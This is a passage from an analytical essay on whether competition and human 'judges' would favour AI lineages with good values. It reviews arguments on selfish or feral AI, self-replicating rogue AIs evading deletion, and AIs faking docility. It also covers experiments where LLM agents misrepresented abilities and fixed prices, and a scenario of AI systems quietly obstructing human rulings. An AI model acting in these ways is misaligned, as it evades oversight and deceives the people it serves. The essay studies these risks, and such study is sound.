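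| Gains from dealing with each other | Cooperation has to pay | AIs that each care about a single thing may have little to trade |
| Cheating is possible but punishable | Many human values exist to stop cheating | If AIs could read one another's thoughts, cheating might vanish and those values with it |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AIs may remember far more than humans |
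| Good communication | Parties can negotiate | AIs might exchange mental states directly |
| Limited computing power | A simple rule such as "don't steal" is cheaper than working out every case | A powerful AI might calculate exactly when stealing pays |

AIs could cooperate better than humans because they would communicate and remember so well. But they might also merge, and then it would be unclear who was cooperating with whom. Millidge admits that everything might eventually converge on a single mind. He advises giving as many AIs as possible decent, overlapping values, so that most have a reason to band together against a bad one.

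He also gives a reason to expect that competition will not leave a single winner. Plankton live under intense competition in a fairly uniform ocean, yet they are extremely diverse. One explanation is frequency-dependent selection. When one species becomes common, others gain by specializing against it, so its advantage shrinks. In the two-lineage example, suppose the bad lineage's 2% advantage shrank as it grew and disappeared when it held 80% of all resources. The good lineage would then settle at 20% instead of falling to 0.04%. Competition of this kind would preserve the good lineage as a hedge because it was rare, whatever its values were.

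Millidge's argument explains why fitness might favour lineages that treat one another well. It gives less reason to expect good treatment of anyone who can't join a coalition. His first condition is roughly equal power, and an obsolete AI system or a farm animal has hardly any. So competition offers the least reward for treating the weak well, which is the behaviour a judge would learn most from.

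### Locusts and stolen strategies

In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk on whether goodness can compete in the long run. He thinks human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI, but he doesn't consider this the hardest problem, because a person whose labour is worthless could still have a highly competitive AI working for their values, just as parents can hire a security guard to protect their children. So he assumes that developers can align AIs with any values they like, and asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage.

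Much of the waste in competition comes from races that nobody wants. Two countries may both build huge arsenals even though each would prefer that both arsenals stayed small. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases, because everyone would gain from an agreement, and better technology may make agreements easier to keep.

He worries more about whether the strategy-stealing assumption is true. This is Paul Christiano's idea that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever their competitors do. A utilitarian can gather resources in all the same ways as an AI that wants only paperclips. The two behave differently only at the end, when one makes happy beings and the other makes paperclips. If the assumption held for all ten lineages, they would grow equally fast, the covariance would be zero, and their shares would stay the same. Competition would then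 leave the hedge intact but could not choose among the lineages.

The assumption fails against values that Carlsmith compares to locusts. A locust-like agent wants to consume resources and expand as fast as possible, and has no further use for what it takes. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wanted the galaxy for something other than expansion couldn't copy that strategy without giving up what it was competing for. It couldn't negotiate with the locust either, because the locust wants the burning itself.

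Good values might also be at a disadvantage in more ordinary ways. An agent with good values may refuse to lie, steal, or use strategies that involve a lot of suffering. It may need to protect fragile humans, and it may stop to think while others act. Its values may be harder to spread by persuasion, and it may devote more resources to making sure that its successors share them.

That last disadvantage means a good lineage can lose in two ways. If checking every new generation lets a rival grow 2% faster, average goodness falls from 0.5 to 0.12 in 100 generations. If the lineage skips the checks, it grows as fast as its rival and keeps its half share. But if it then loses 1% of its remaining goodness each generation, it ends with 37% of its original goodness, and the average falls to 0.18. Skipping the checks only moves the loss from the covariance term of the Price equation to the transmission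 term.

Carlsmith concedes that he chose the locust because it would win, and that real competition might never produce anything like it. A commenter on his talk puts the chance that war in space would favour defenders at roughly 80%. At those odds, letting locusts do as they liked would lose only about 20% of the value of the future. Carlsmith is wary of anyone confident about space warfare tactics.

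A world of locusts might have some value too. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if consciousness comes with intelligence, they might be conscious. They might cooperate, and constant competition might keep them varied and interesting. Carlsmith takes these possibilities seriously but doesn't rely on them. When one of two correlated things is under strong selection and the other isn't, he expects the correlation to break down eventually.

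An audience member suggested that markets reward goodness, because firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that a market serves people's preferences in proportion to their money. Two unconscious AIs, one that wants staples and one that wants paperclips, could trade in a perfectly efficient market. He concluded that the best futures probably require limits on competition, at least from locust-like values, although enforcing those limits could lead to stagnation or tyranny.

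### Wild or domesticated

Carlsmith's locusts belong to the distant future, but Hendrycks argues that selection for selfish AI has already begun. He calls an AI selfish if it tends to spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. A system with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so it will usually do better. An AI also lasts longer if it is hard to switch off. If some developers build unselfish systems, others will build selfish ones that outcompete them.

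In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet breeders have produced many gentle, obedient breeds by not letting aggressive dogs reproduce. Selection tends to produce selfish animals when it is blind, but developers and customers have foresight and decide which AI systems to copy and which to abandon. Boudry and Friederich argue that, for now, AI is closer to a domesticated species than a wild one.

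They add that competition hasn't always made technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it, and a serious failure can ruin an airline. Nuclear power has become safer too. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, since it has far more uses and its designers don't fully understand how it works. But they note that breeders produced tame dogs without understanding genetics.

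Hendrycks had anticipated this reply. He thinks that the difference between natural and artificial selection means little when competition determines what people select. A company that must match its rivals or go bankrupt doesn't really choose the AI it deploys. Boudry and Friederich could point to airlines again, but airlines became safer partly because passengers could see when a plane had crashed, whereas customers may never find out that an AI has deceived them.

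Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human control, blind selection could make them selfish and dangerous. They also warn that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight and an army might want lethal AI. But they object to the argument that clever AIs might fake docility to get through selection, because an AI would already need selfish goals to have a reason to fake it.

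The biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reopened the dispute in 2026 with a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that they draw much the same distinction under different names. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises without human control. They doubt that human control will last, and TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports their comparison with bacteria that evolved resistance to antibiotics. Any imperfect attempt to control how AIs reproduce will favour the ones that are good at escaping it. If each rogue AI made 200 copies of itself and developers deleted 99% of them, the number of rogue AIs would still double each generation, and all of them would descend from copies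 that escaped deletion.

Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) replies that this scenario is further off than suggested. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a reason to agree, at least for current language models. Natural selection gave animals values that stand in for fitness. An animal spits out a bitter berry because ancestors that disliked the taste were less likely to poison themselves. Language models got their values from human writing instead, and Heylighen argues that they have no comparable drive to survive.

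Whichever side of this dispute is right, fitness doesn't reliably select the best values among the ten lineages. If AI is feral, fitness favors whatever spreads. If it is domesticated, fitness favors whatever developers and customers select, so the result depends on how well they recognize good values. The judges would then be millions of people choosing an assistant, which isn't the same as choosing the best values.

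### Experiments with evolving agents

Researchers can now watch populations of language-model agents evolve. In an early experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a giving game, with each agent starting with 10 units. In each round the agents met in pairs, and one of each pair could give some units to the other, who received double the amount. All the agents would gain if they all gave, but each did better by keeping its units. No agent met the same partner again, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation. A donor could see what its partner had given the round before, what that partner's own previous partner had given, and so on for up to three rounds.

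After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times for each of three models. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, those based on GPT-4o became slightly less so, and those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement.

Luck at the start seemed to matter. Cooperation took off in the three Claude runs where the first generation gave away at least 50% on average, and failed in the two where it gave 44% and 47%. The rules mattered too. When donors could see only one round back, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents. When agents could spend units to destroy some of a partner's as punishment, the Claude agents ended up with more units and hardly ever used the option. The Gemini agents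 used it in 14% of encounters and ended up with far fewer.

Selection and transmission, the two parts of the Price equation, may both have contributed. Selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations of Claude's best run and in two generations of GPT-4o's best run. Transmission also differed, as new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes say they would need a further experiment to separate the two effects.

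*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* compared selection by market success with random selection. In each run, 20 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Every answer earned 100 units of currency. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and another charged 1 unit for each token they wrote. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by altered copies of successful ones. In the control, the researchers removed and copied agents at random.

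| Condition | Correct answers in round 1 | Correct answers in round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% |
| No selection | 38% | 67% |

The rise without selection wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting a prompt may improve it. In the market that charged for tokens, which had no penalty for wrong answers, prompts got worse overall. Agents that wrote less made more mistakes, so selecting for short answers also selected for bad ones. By the end, some prompts told the agent to be "a silent calculator". The agents never learned the rules, so they couldn't have been gaming them.

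Accuracy here was in the same position as goodness would be among AI lineages. The market didn't reward accuracy directly, so what happened to it depended on how it correlated with what the market did reward. The researchers could measure that correlation in advance, but for goodness we don't know its size or even whether it is positive.

Other recent experiments show that outcomes depend heavily on the rules of the game. *CoopEval* (2026) let mixed populations of models adapt towards whichever models were doing best in social dilemmas, where each player gains by exploiting the others. With mechanisms such as binding contracts, this adaptation raised cooperative outcomes to between 90% and 100%. In one game with contracts, a Qwen model's share of the population shrank. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) simulated competition among equal starting numbers of agents with cooperative,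 deceptive or purely payoff-maximizing objectives. In one of the games, the payoff maximizers took over.

Some environments rewarded deception. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions between rounds. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. El and Zou (2025) found that agents trained to compete for an audience's approval also behaved more harmfully.

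Selection can also leave several strategies in place. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated users who copied more successful users' choice of model and instructions but sometimes tried something new. Over 2,000 generations, the population kept fluctuating around a typical mix of approaches and never settled on one. Continued experimentation might therefore keep a hedge from disappearing, although it wouldn't necessarily bring back a particular lost lineage.

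The environments that rewarded cooperation let agents see how others had behaved or bind them to an agreement. Researchers designed those rules, just as a referee would have to design and enforce rules for trade between lineages. Even with good rules, cooperation benefits the participants and may harm everyone else. In an experiment by Tian (2026), also described in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, two agents cooperated effectively by fixing prices.

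## Giving the chosen lineage influence

Suppose the judge is certain to pick the right lineage (a = 1) and there are ten lineages. The good lineage's expected share then depends only on m, the fraction of all resources that the judge can move. The earlier formula gives a share of 0.82 if m is 0.8, but only 0.19 if m is 0.1.

### Ways to shift influence

The judge could strengthen the good lineage in several ways, which ask very different things of the other nine:

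| Means | What the other lineages must accept | How easily the judge could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Fewer chips to train and run their systems | Fairly easily, while the judge controls the data centres |
| Copying rights | A limit on how many copies they run, and inspections to find hidden ones | With difficulty, because someone would have to shut down running copies |
| Property | Handing over money, land or factories | With difficulty, once the new owner has used them |
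| Legal authority | Obeying laws that a rival writes or interprets | With great difficulty, because the rival could change the rules for removing it |
| Persuasion | A rival speaking freely to their users | Partly, because opinions may drift back |
| Voluntary imitation | Nothing, unless they choose to copy the good lineage's values | Only if the lineages that changed agree to change back |

Voluntary imitation is the least coercive of these methods and probably the least reliable. A lineage that wants to fill its galaxies with paperclips has no reason, by its own values, to want anything else.

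The judge can avoid confiscating anything by assigning only new resources. If total resources double and the good lineage receives all the growth, m is 0.5. For m to reach 0.8, total resources must grow to five times their original level. That may be quite feasible. *How to make the future better* points out that the sun produces a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. The other nine lineages would still lose relative influence and might resist for that reason.

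A small advantage might also grow without further help. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes a feedback loop in which companies with more data, computing power and talent build better products, win more customers and can then afford more of all three. A judge could start this loop for the good lineage, but so can competition, for any lineage that happens to be ahead.

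### Where judges are likely to exist

All of this assumes that a judge with some power exists. Several writers have given reasons to think that such a judge is most likely to exist where it is least useful. They were discussing the argument that people who don't know whether humanity's future will be good should keep humanity going anyway, because their descendants will know more and could still decide not to settle space, or even to let humanity die out.

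Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, think this option is worth fairly little. To use it well, future people would need good values and judgement. They would have to resist strong economic incentives and stop every group from settling space. But people like that would probably do so fairly well anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures that indifferent or malicious agents control, and such agents wouldn't use the option.

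Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up values for settling space. The future is equally likely to belong to good or indifferent actors, and the correct moral view is equally likely to be balanced or to focus on preventing bad things:

| Correct moral view | Indifferent actors | Good actors |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on preventing bad things | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can choose not to settle |
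| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

If the two uncertainties are independent, the option raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25. If indifferent actors also refrained whenever settling space would be bad, the average would rise to 25.

*Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (Gloor, 2018) similarly argues that if careful, open-minded altruists control the future, they will already have averted most bad outcomes. The danger is that things go wrong by accident and become irreversible. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* (Rozendal, 2019) adds that future people need both the ability and the motivation to change course. These correspond roughly to amplification and recognition, and a future with both would probably be good already.

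The 2023 forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several of these arguments. It also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who warns that if people settle space before reflecting together on morality, the distances between their civilizations could make later coordination very difficult. AI systems that permanently disempowered people could also take the choice away.

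The objection also applies to AI lineages because the conditions that allow a fair judge to work tend to produce good outcomes without one. Lineages that would obey a ruling against their own interests probably also keep their promises and respect one another's property. If one ruthless lineage has seized everything, nobody is left to enforce a ruling.

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. One is orderly and has a judge, who can add 0.1 to the value of the future. In the other, a judge could add 0.9, but there isn't one. The expected gain from judging is:

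0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05

Multiplying the average chance of having a judge (0.5) by the average amount at stake (0.5) gives 0.25, which is five times too high. Any estimate that uses the same m for every possible world risks the same mistake.

The objection seems stronger for catastrophes than for missed opportunities. An orderly world would probably prevent a catastrophe without a judge, but it could still waste most of its resources. If ten lineages live in peace with fixed shares and value is proportional to share, the future achieves only a tenth of its potential. A perfect judge with complete power could then add 0.9 in the orderly world too, and the expected gain would be 0.45. MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a surviving future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If he is right, a judge may be able to add a lot of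 value even in a peaceful world. But if the other nine lineages are easygoers, who will sell distant galaxies cheaply, trade might achieve most of this gain without a judge.

Gloor concedes that option value still makes preventing extinction considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so, and gives three reasons. Some risk would remain even after long reflection. Our descendants will know more about the world and may discover something that changes which risks matter. If many people come to value creating good things after reflecting, the future is probably better by that standard than it looks today. New knowledge seems the most important reason for lineages, because a well-run world could be spending most of its resources on something nobody has yet recognized as worthless.

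One commenter on the 2023 post worried that readers would take its title to mean that trying to increase option value never works. The post's arguments are about preventing extinction, which keeps a choice open without making anyone more likely to choose well. Keeping ten lineages alive is similar. Building institutions that could still enforce a fair ruling in a badly run world would be more useful, but much harder.

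### Keeping the vote but losing the power

People could lose the ability to enforce a ruling without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways people keep economies, cultures and states roughly in line with what they want. They exert explicit control when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have implicit influence because these systems need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

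AI could remove the implicit influence by doing these jobs better or more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to listen to citizens whose taxes they don't need. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Each step could look like an improvement, with less crime and more efficient public services. Competition would push governments and companies to keep giving these jobs to AI.

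A human judge of lineages could end up in this position. Suppose people deliberate carefully and vote to move resources to the fourth lineage, but systems from the seventh run the tax office, the police and most of the data centres. These systems could obstruct the order without openly refusing it, by drafting it with many exceptions or reporting one technical delay after another. If m fell from 0.8 to 0.1 as a result, a judge who was right half the time would give the good lineage an expected share of 0.14 instead of 0.42, even though the people's judgement had not got worse.

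The obvious remedies also have problems. Governments could tax AI profits and share the money, but people would then depend on the state for their income, which would give it more power over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Governments could also restrict what AI systems own, but the more profit these restrictions sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to evade them. Countries without such restrictions might also become the most powerful. Even owning capital might not be enough to keep people influential. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its strong starting position.

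The argument rests on incentives and historical parallels, so it is hard to say how quickly any of this would happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this account and a similar one, and points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a shortage of chips or a deliberate slowdown could interrupt that progress and give people time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make. A society that wanted to preserve its ability to judge could also test that ability directly by occasionally issuing small rulings and checking whether the resources moved.

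### Early allocations that last

The resources of space may be almost impossible to reassign once they have owners, though assigning them before then may be easy. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill explains that owners could keep their star systems indefinitely if these are much easier to defend than to attack. Some owners might trade star systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

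A finders-keepers rule would give nearly everything to the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A more principled procedure could also produce a bad result if its designers had the wrong principles. MacAskill thinks the decision could come surprisingly soon after AI begins to accelerate technological progress. Sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output.

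Allocations of power on Earth might last too. Forethought describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that can stay in power for 10 years uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Its leaders might live indefinitely, and AI institutions like those described earlier could keep enforcing their rules. The leaders might not need to spy on their citizens, because they could design future generations to approve of them.

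The judge's power could therefore fall suddenly once the galaxies are settled. Before then, the judge could assign the good lineage most of the unclaimed galaxies without taking anything from anyone, but afterwards the judge might have to conquer them one by one. MacAskill is not certain that any of this will happen. He expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third, mostly through things other than human extinction or AI takeover.

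### The decentralist dilemma

Many people want diverse AI systems because they distrust central control. But a judge who can take 80% of all resources from unwilling lineages has to be stronger than all of them together, and could probably take the rest as well. Anyone who captured the judge would control nearly everything. A judge weak enough to avoid this danger could not do much to help the good lineage.

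Such an authority might arise without anyone planning it. *How to make the future better* suggests that whichever project controls superintelligent AI could gradually become something like a world government. Its board would decide what the AI obeys, and the AI might do nearly all of the world's work. A project that set out only to evaluate lineages could end up in the same position.

How much this matters depends on the chance of capture, c. If a bad lineage that captured the judge would take everything and leave a future worth nothing, the fair judge with great power is worth (1 − c) × 0.42. This is better than ten fixed shares, worth 0.10, if c is below 76%, and better than today's best guess, worth 0.3, if c is below 29%. If value is the square root of the good lineage's share, the judge does better than fixed shares only if c is below about 40%.

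So a powerful judge can be worth having even if capture is fairly likely, as long as the worst result of capture is waste. But capture could lead to something much worse. MacAskill thinks people who become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. If a captured future were as bad as the best future is good, the 76% limit would fall to 23%.

### Dividing the judge's power

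One reply to the dilemma is to divide the power among many judges. Suppose that ten judges each move 8% of all resources and are each independently right half the time. The good lineage's expected share is still 0.42, but its chance of ending up with only 2% falls from 50% with a single judge to about 0.1%, because all ten judges would have to be wrong. If value grows as the square root of share, dividing the power raises the hedge's value from 0.52 to 0.64.

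The ten judges would need to reason independently, and we have seen that panels of AI judges often don't. They would also need a way to make the losers comply. If each judge has its own police force, the largest lineage could defeat the forces one at a time, but a single shared force would again be a central authority. Some existing arrangements suggest a compromise in which different bodies can block each other but none can act alone. *How to make the future better* recommends that armies buy AI from several providers and that several branches of government oversee how the armies use it.

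Another reply is to let people leave one lineage for another and take their resources with them. Each user would then do part of the judging, and nobody would have to decide for everyone. The lineages would have to let users take their data and money elsewhere, but they wouldn't have to obey a rival. This works only for resources that users own. If people own 30% of everything and lineages own the rest, m can't be more than 0.3, and a fair judgement by users would give the good lineage an expected share of 0.22. A lineage that supported itself with its own factories and investments could remain powerful even if it lost every user.

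Some beings under a lineage's control, such as animals or obsolete AI systems, may be unable to leave. Others may not want to leave if the lineage designed them to be content. Clarke and Whittlestone warn that powerful persuasion tools could split the world into communities that hardly talk to one another. People in such a community might never hear that another lineage was better.

### Small shifts that expire

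A judge could also act in small steps. Suppose each ruling moves 10% of every lineage's resources to the chosen one. Sixteen rulings would move slightly more than a single 80% shift, but each mistake would take only a tenth of what the good lineage had. This helps if the judge learns between rulings or if its errors vary. A judge who made the same mistake all sixteen times would still leave the good lineage with only about 2%.

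Small steps can also add up to a large change that nobody meant to make permanent. If six rulings in a row favored the same lineage, it would hold 52% of all resources and might be strong enough to ignore a later ruling against it.

MacAskill's remedy is to make new laws and institutions explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Lineages might likewise accept a ruling more readily if it would expire. MacAskill suggests that expiry could depend on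 the amount of computation done instead of the calendar, which would make sense if AI systems went through many generations in a few years.

For AI lineages, this means lending resources to the chosen lineage instead of giving them away. Computing power is suitable for this, and much easier to lend than a galaxy, because whoever runs a data centre can stop renting it out.

An expiry date helps only if somebody can enforce it. Suppose a judge who is right half the time moves 80% of all resources, and a better judge, who is right 75% of the time, later reviews the decision with the same power. If the chosen lineage always obeys the review, the good lineage's expected share rises from 0.42 to 0.68. But a good lineage might be more willing to obey than a bad one. If good lineages always obey and bad ones never do, the expected share falls to 0.39, which is worse than with no review, because the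 review can then overturn only correct decisions.

MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, is more hopeful that short commitments can lead to better ones. For example, the country that leads in AI might pause frontier development for a month and use that month to decide whether to extend the pause. A global convention might write a constitution that lasts one year and negotiate the next one during that year. People could take as long as they needed to reflect without first agreeing to a long delay. However, a commenter pointed out that a series of longer-lasting constitutions could also lead gradually to lock-in. Another thought that people who want faster progress might see a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one, making their support harder to win.

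### A minimum share for the losers

The judge could also guarantee every lineage a minimum share. This limits the damage from a wrong choice, but also limits how much the good lineage can gain from a right one. With ten lineages and a judge who is right half the time, the value of the future is:

| Minimum share | Value proportional to share | Value is the square root of share | Full value once share reaches 5% |
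|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 10% (no judge) | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

With no minimum share, the judge gives everything to one lineage and the hedge ends. Under proportional value, this seems best unless a later judge will choose again, in which case keeping the losing lineages can be better, as with the coding agents. Guaranteeing every lineage 2% reduces the good lineage's expected share from 0.50 to 0.42. If the better judge in the earlier example could then correct the decision, whichever lineage had won, the expected share would rise to 0.68. The minimum is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a review is at least about 30%.

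A guaranteed minimum share could make the losers less likely to fight. MacAskill similarly argues that, for countries racing to build superintelligence, 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. But as in the moral parliament, a party whose values are linear in resources has no reason to prefer the guaranteed share.

The smaller lineages' minimum shares also need protection from the winner, which might hold 82% of all resources while each of the others holds 2%. If defence is much easier than attack, small lineages could protect themselves, but the judge would also find it harder to move resources. A minimum share would be a mistake for a lineage that could use even 2% of resources to ruin the future for everyone.

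### When to act

Clarke and Whittlestone describe a problem in governing technology known as the Collingridge dilemma. It is hard to foresee a technology's effects early on, but once they are visible, changing its course may be difficult and expensive. A judge of lineages faces the same problem, because a tends to rise with time while m tends to fall. The figures below are invented, but they show how the two might combine for ten lineages:

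| Years waited | Chance of choosing correctly (a) | Fraction the judge can move (m) | Good lineage's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The judge does best by acting after 10 to 20 years. After 40 years, the judge is more accurate but has hardly any power left. As a rough rule, waiting a little longer helps while the judge's advantage over chance (a − 1/N) grows by a larger percentage than m shrinks. The table assumes that the lineages' shares stay equal until the judge acts. Even if competition had reduced the good lineage to almost nothing by year 20, a judge acting then would still raise that lineage's expected share to 0.39.

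Nobody knows these curves in advance, so it would be risky to plan on acting at exactly the right moment. Slowing the decline in m might be more robust. If the judge could still move 80% of all resources after 30 years, the expected share would be 0.62 instead of 0.33. *How to make the future better* suggests, for example, that new space laws could forbid travel beyond the solar system, or claims to resources there, without international agreement. People could adopt such a rule now without knowing which lineage is good.

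Such a rule would have to bind everyone able to break it. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of Tokugawa Japan, where firearms largely disappeared and a social order led by samurai lasted for more than 200 years. After 1853, the threat of Western colonization forced Japan to take up firearms again. If ten lineages agreed not to settle other stars until they had chosen the best values, an eleventh that had never joined could likewise force them to abandon the agreement.
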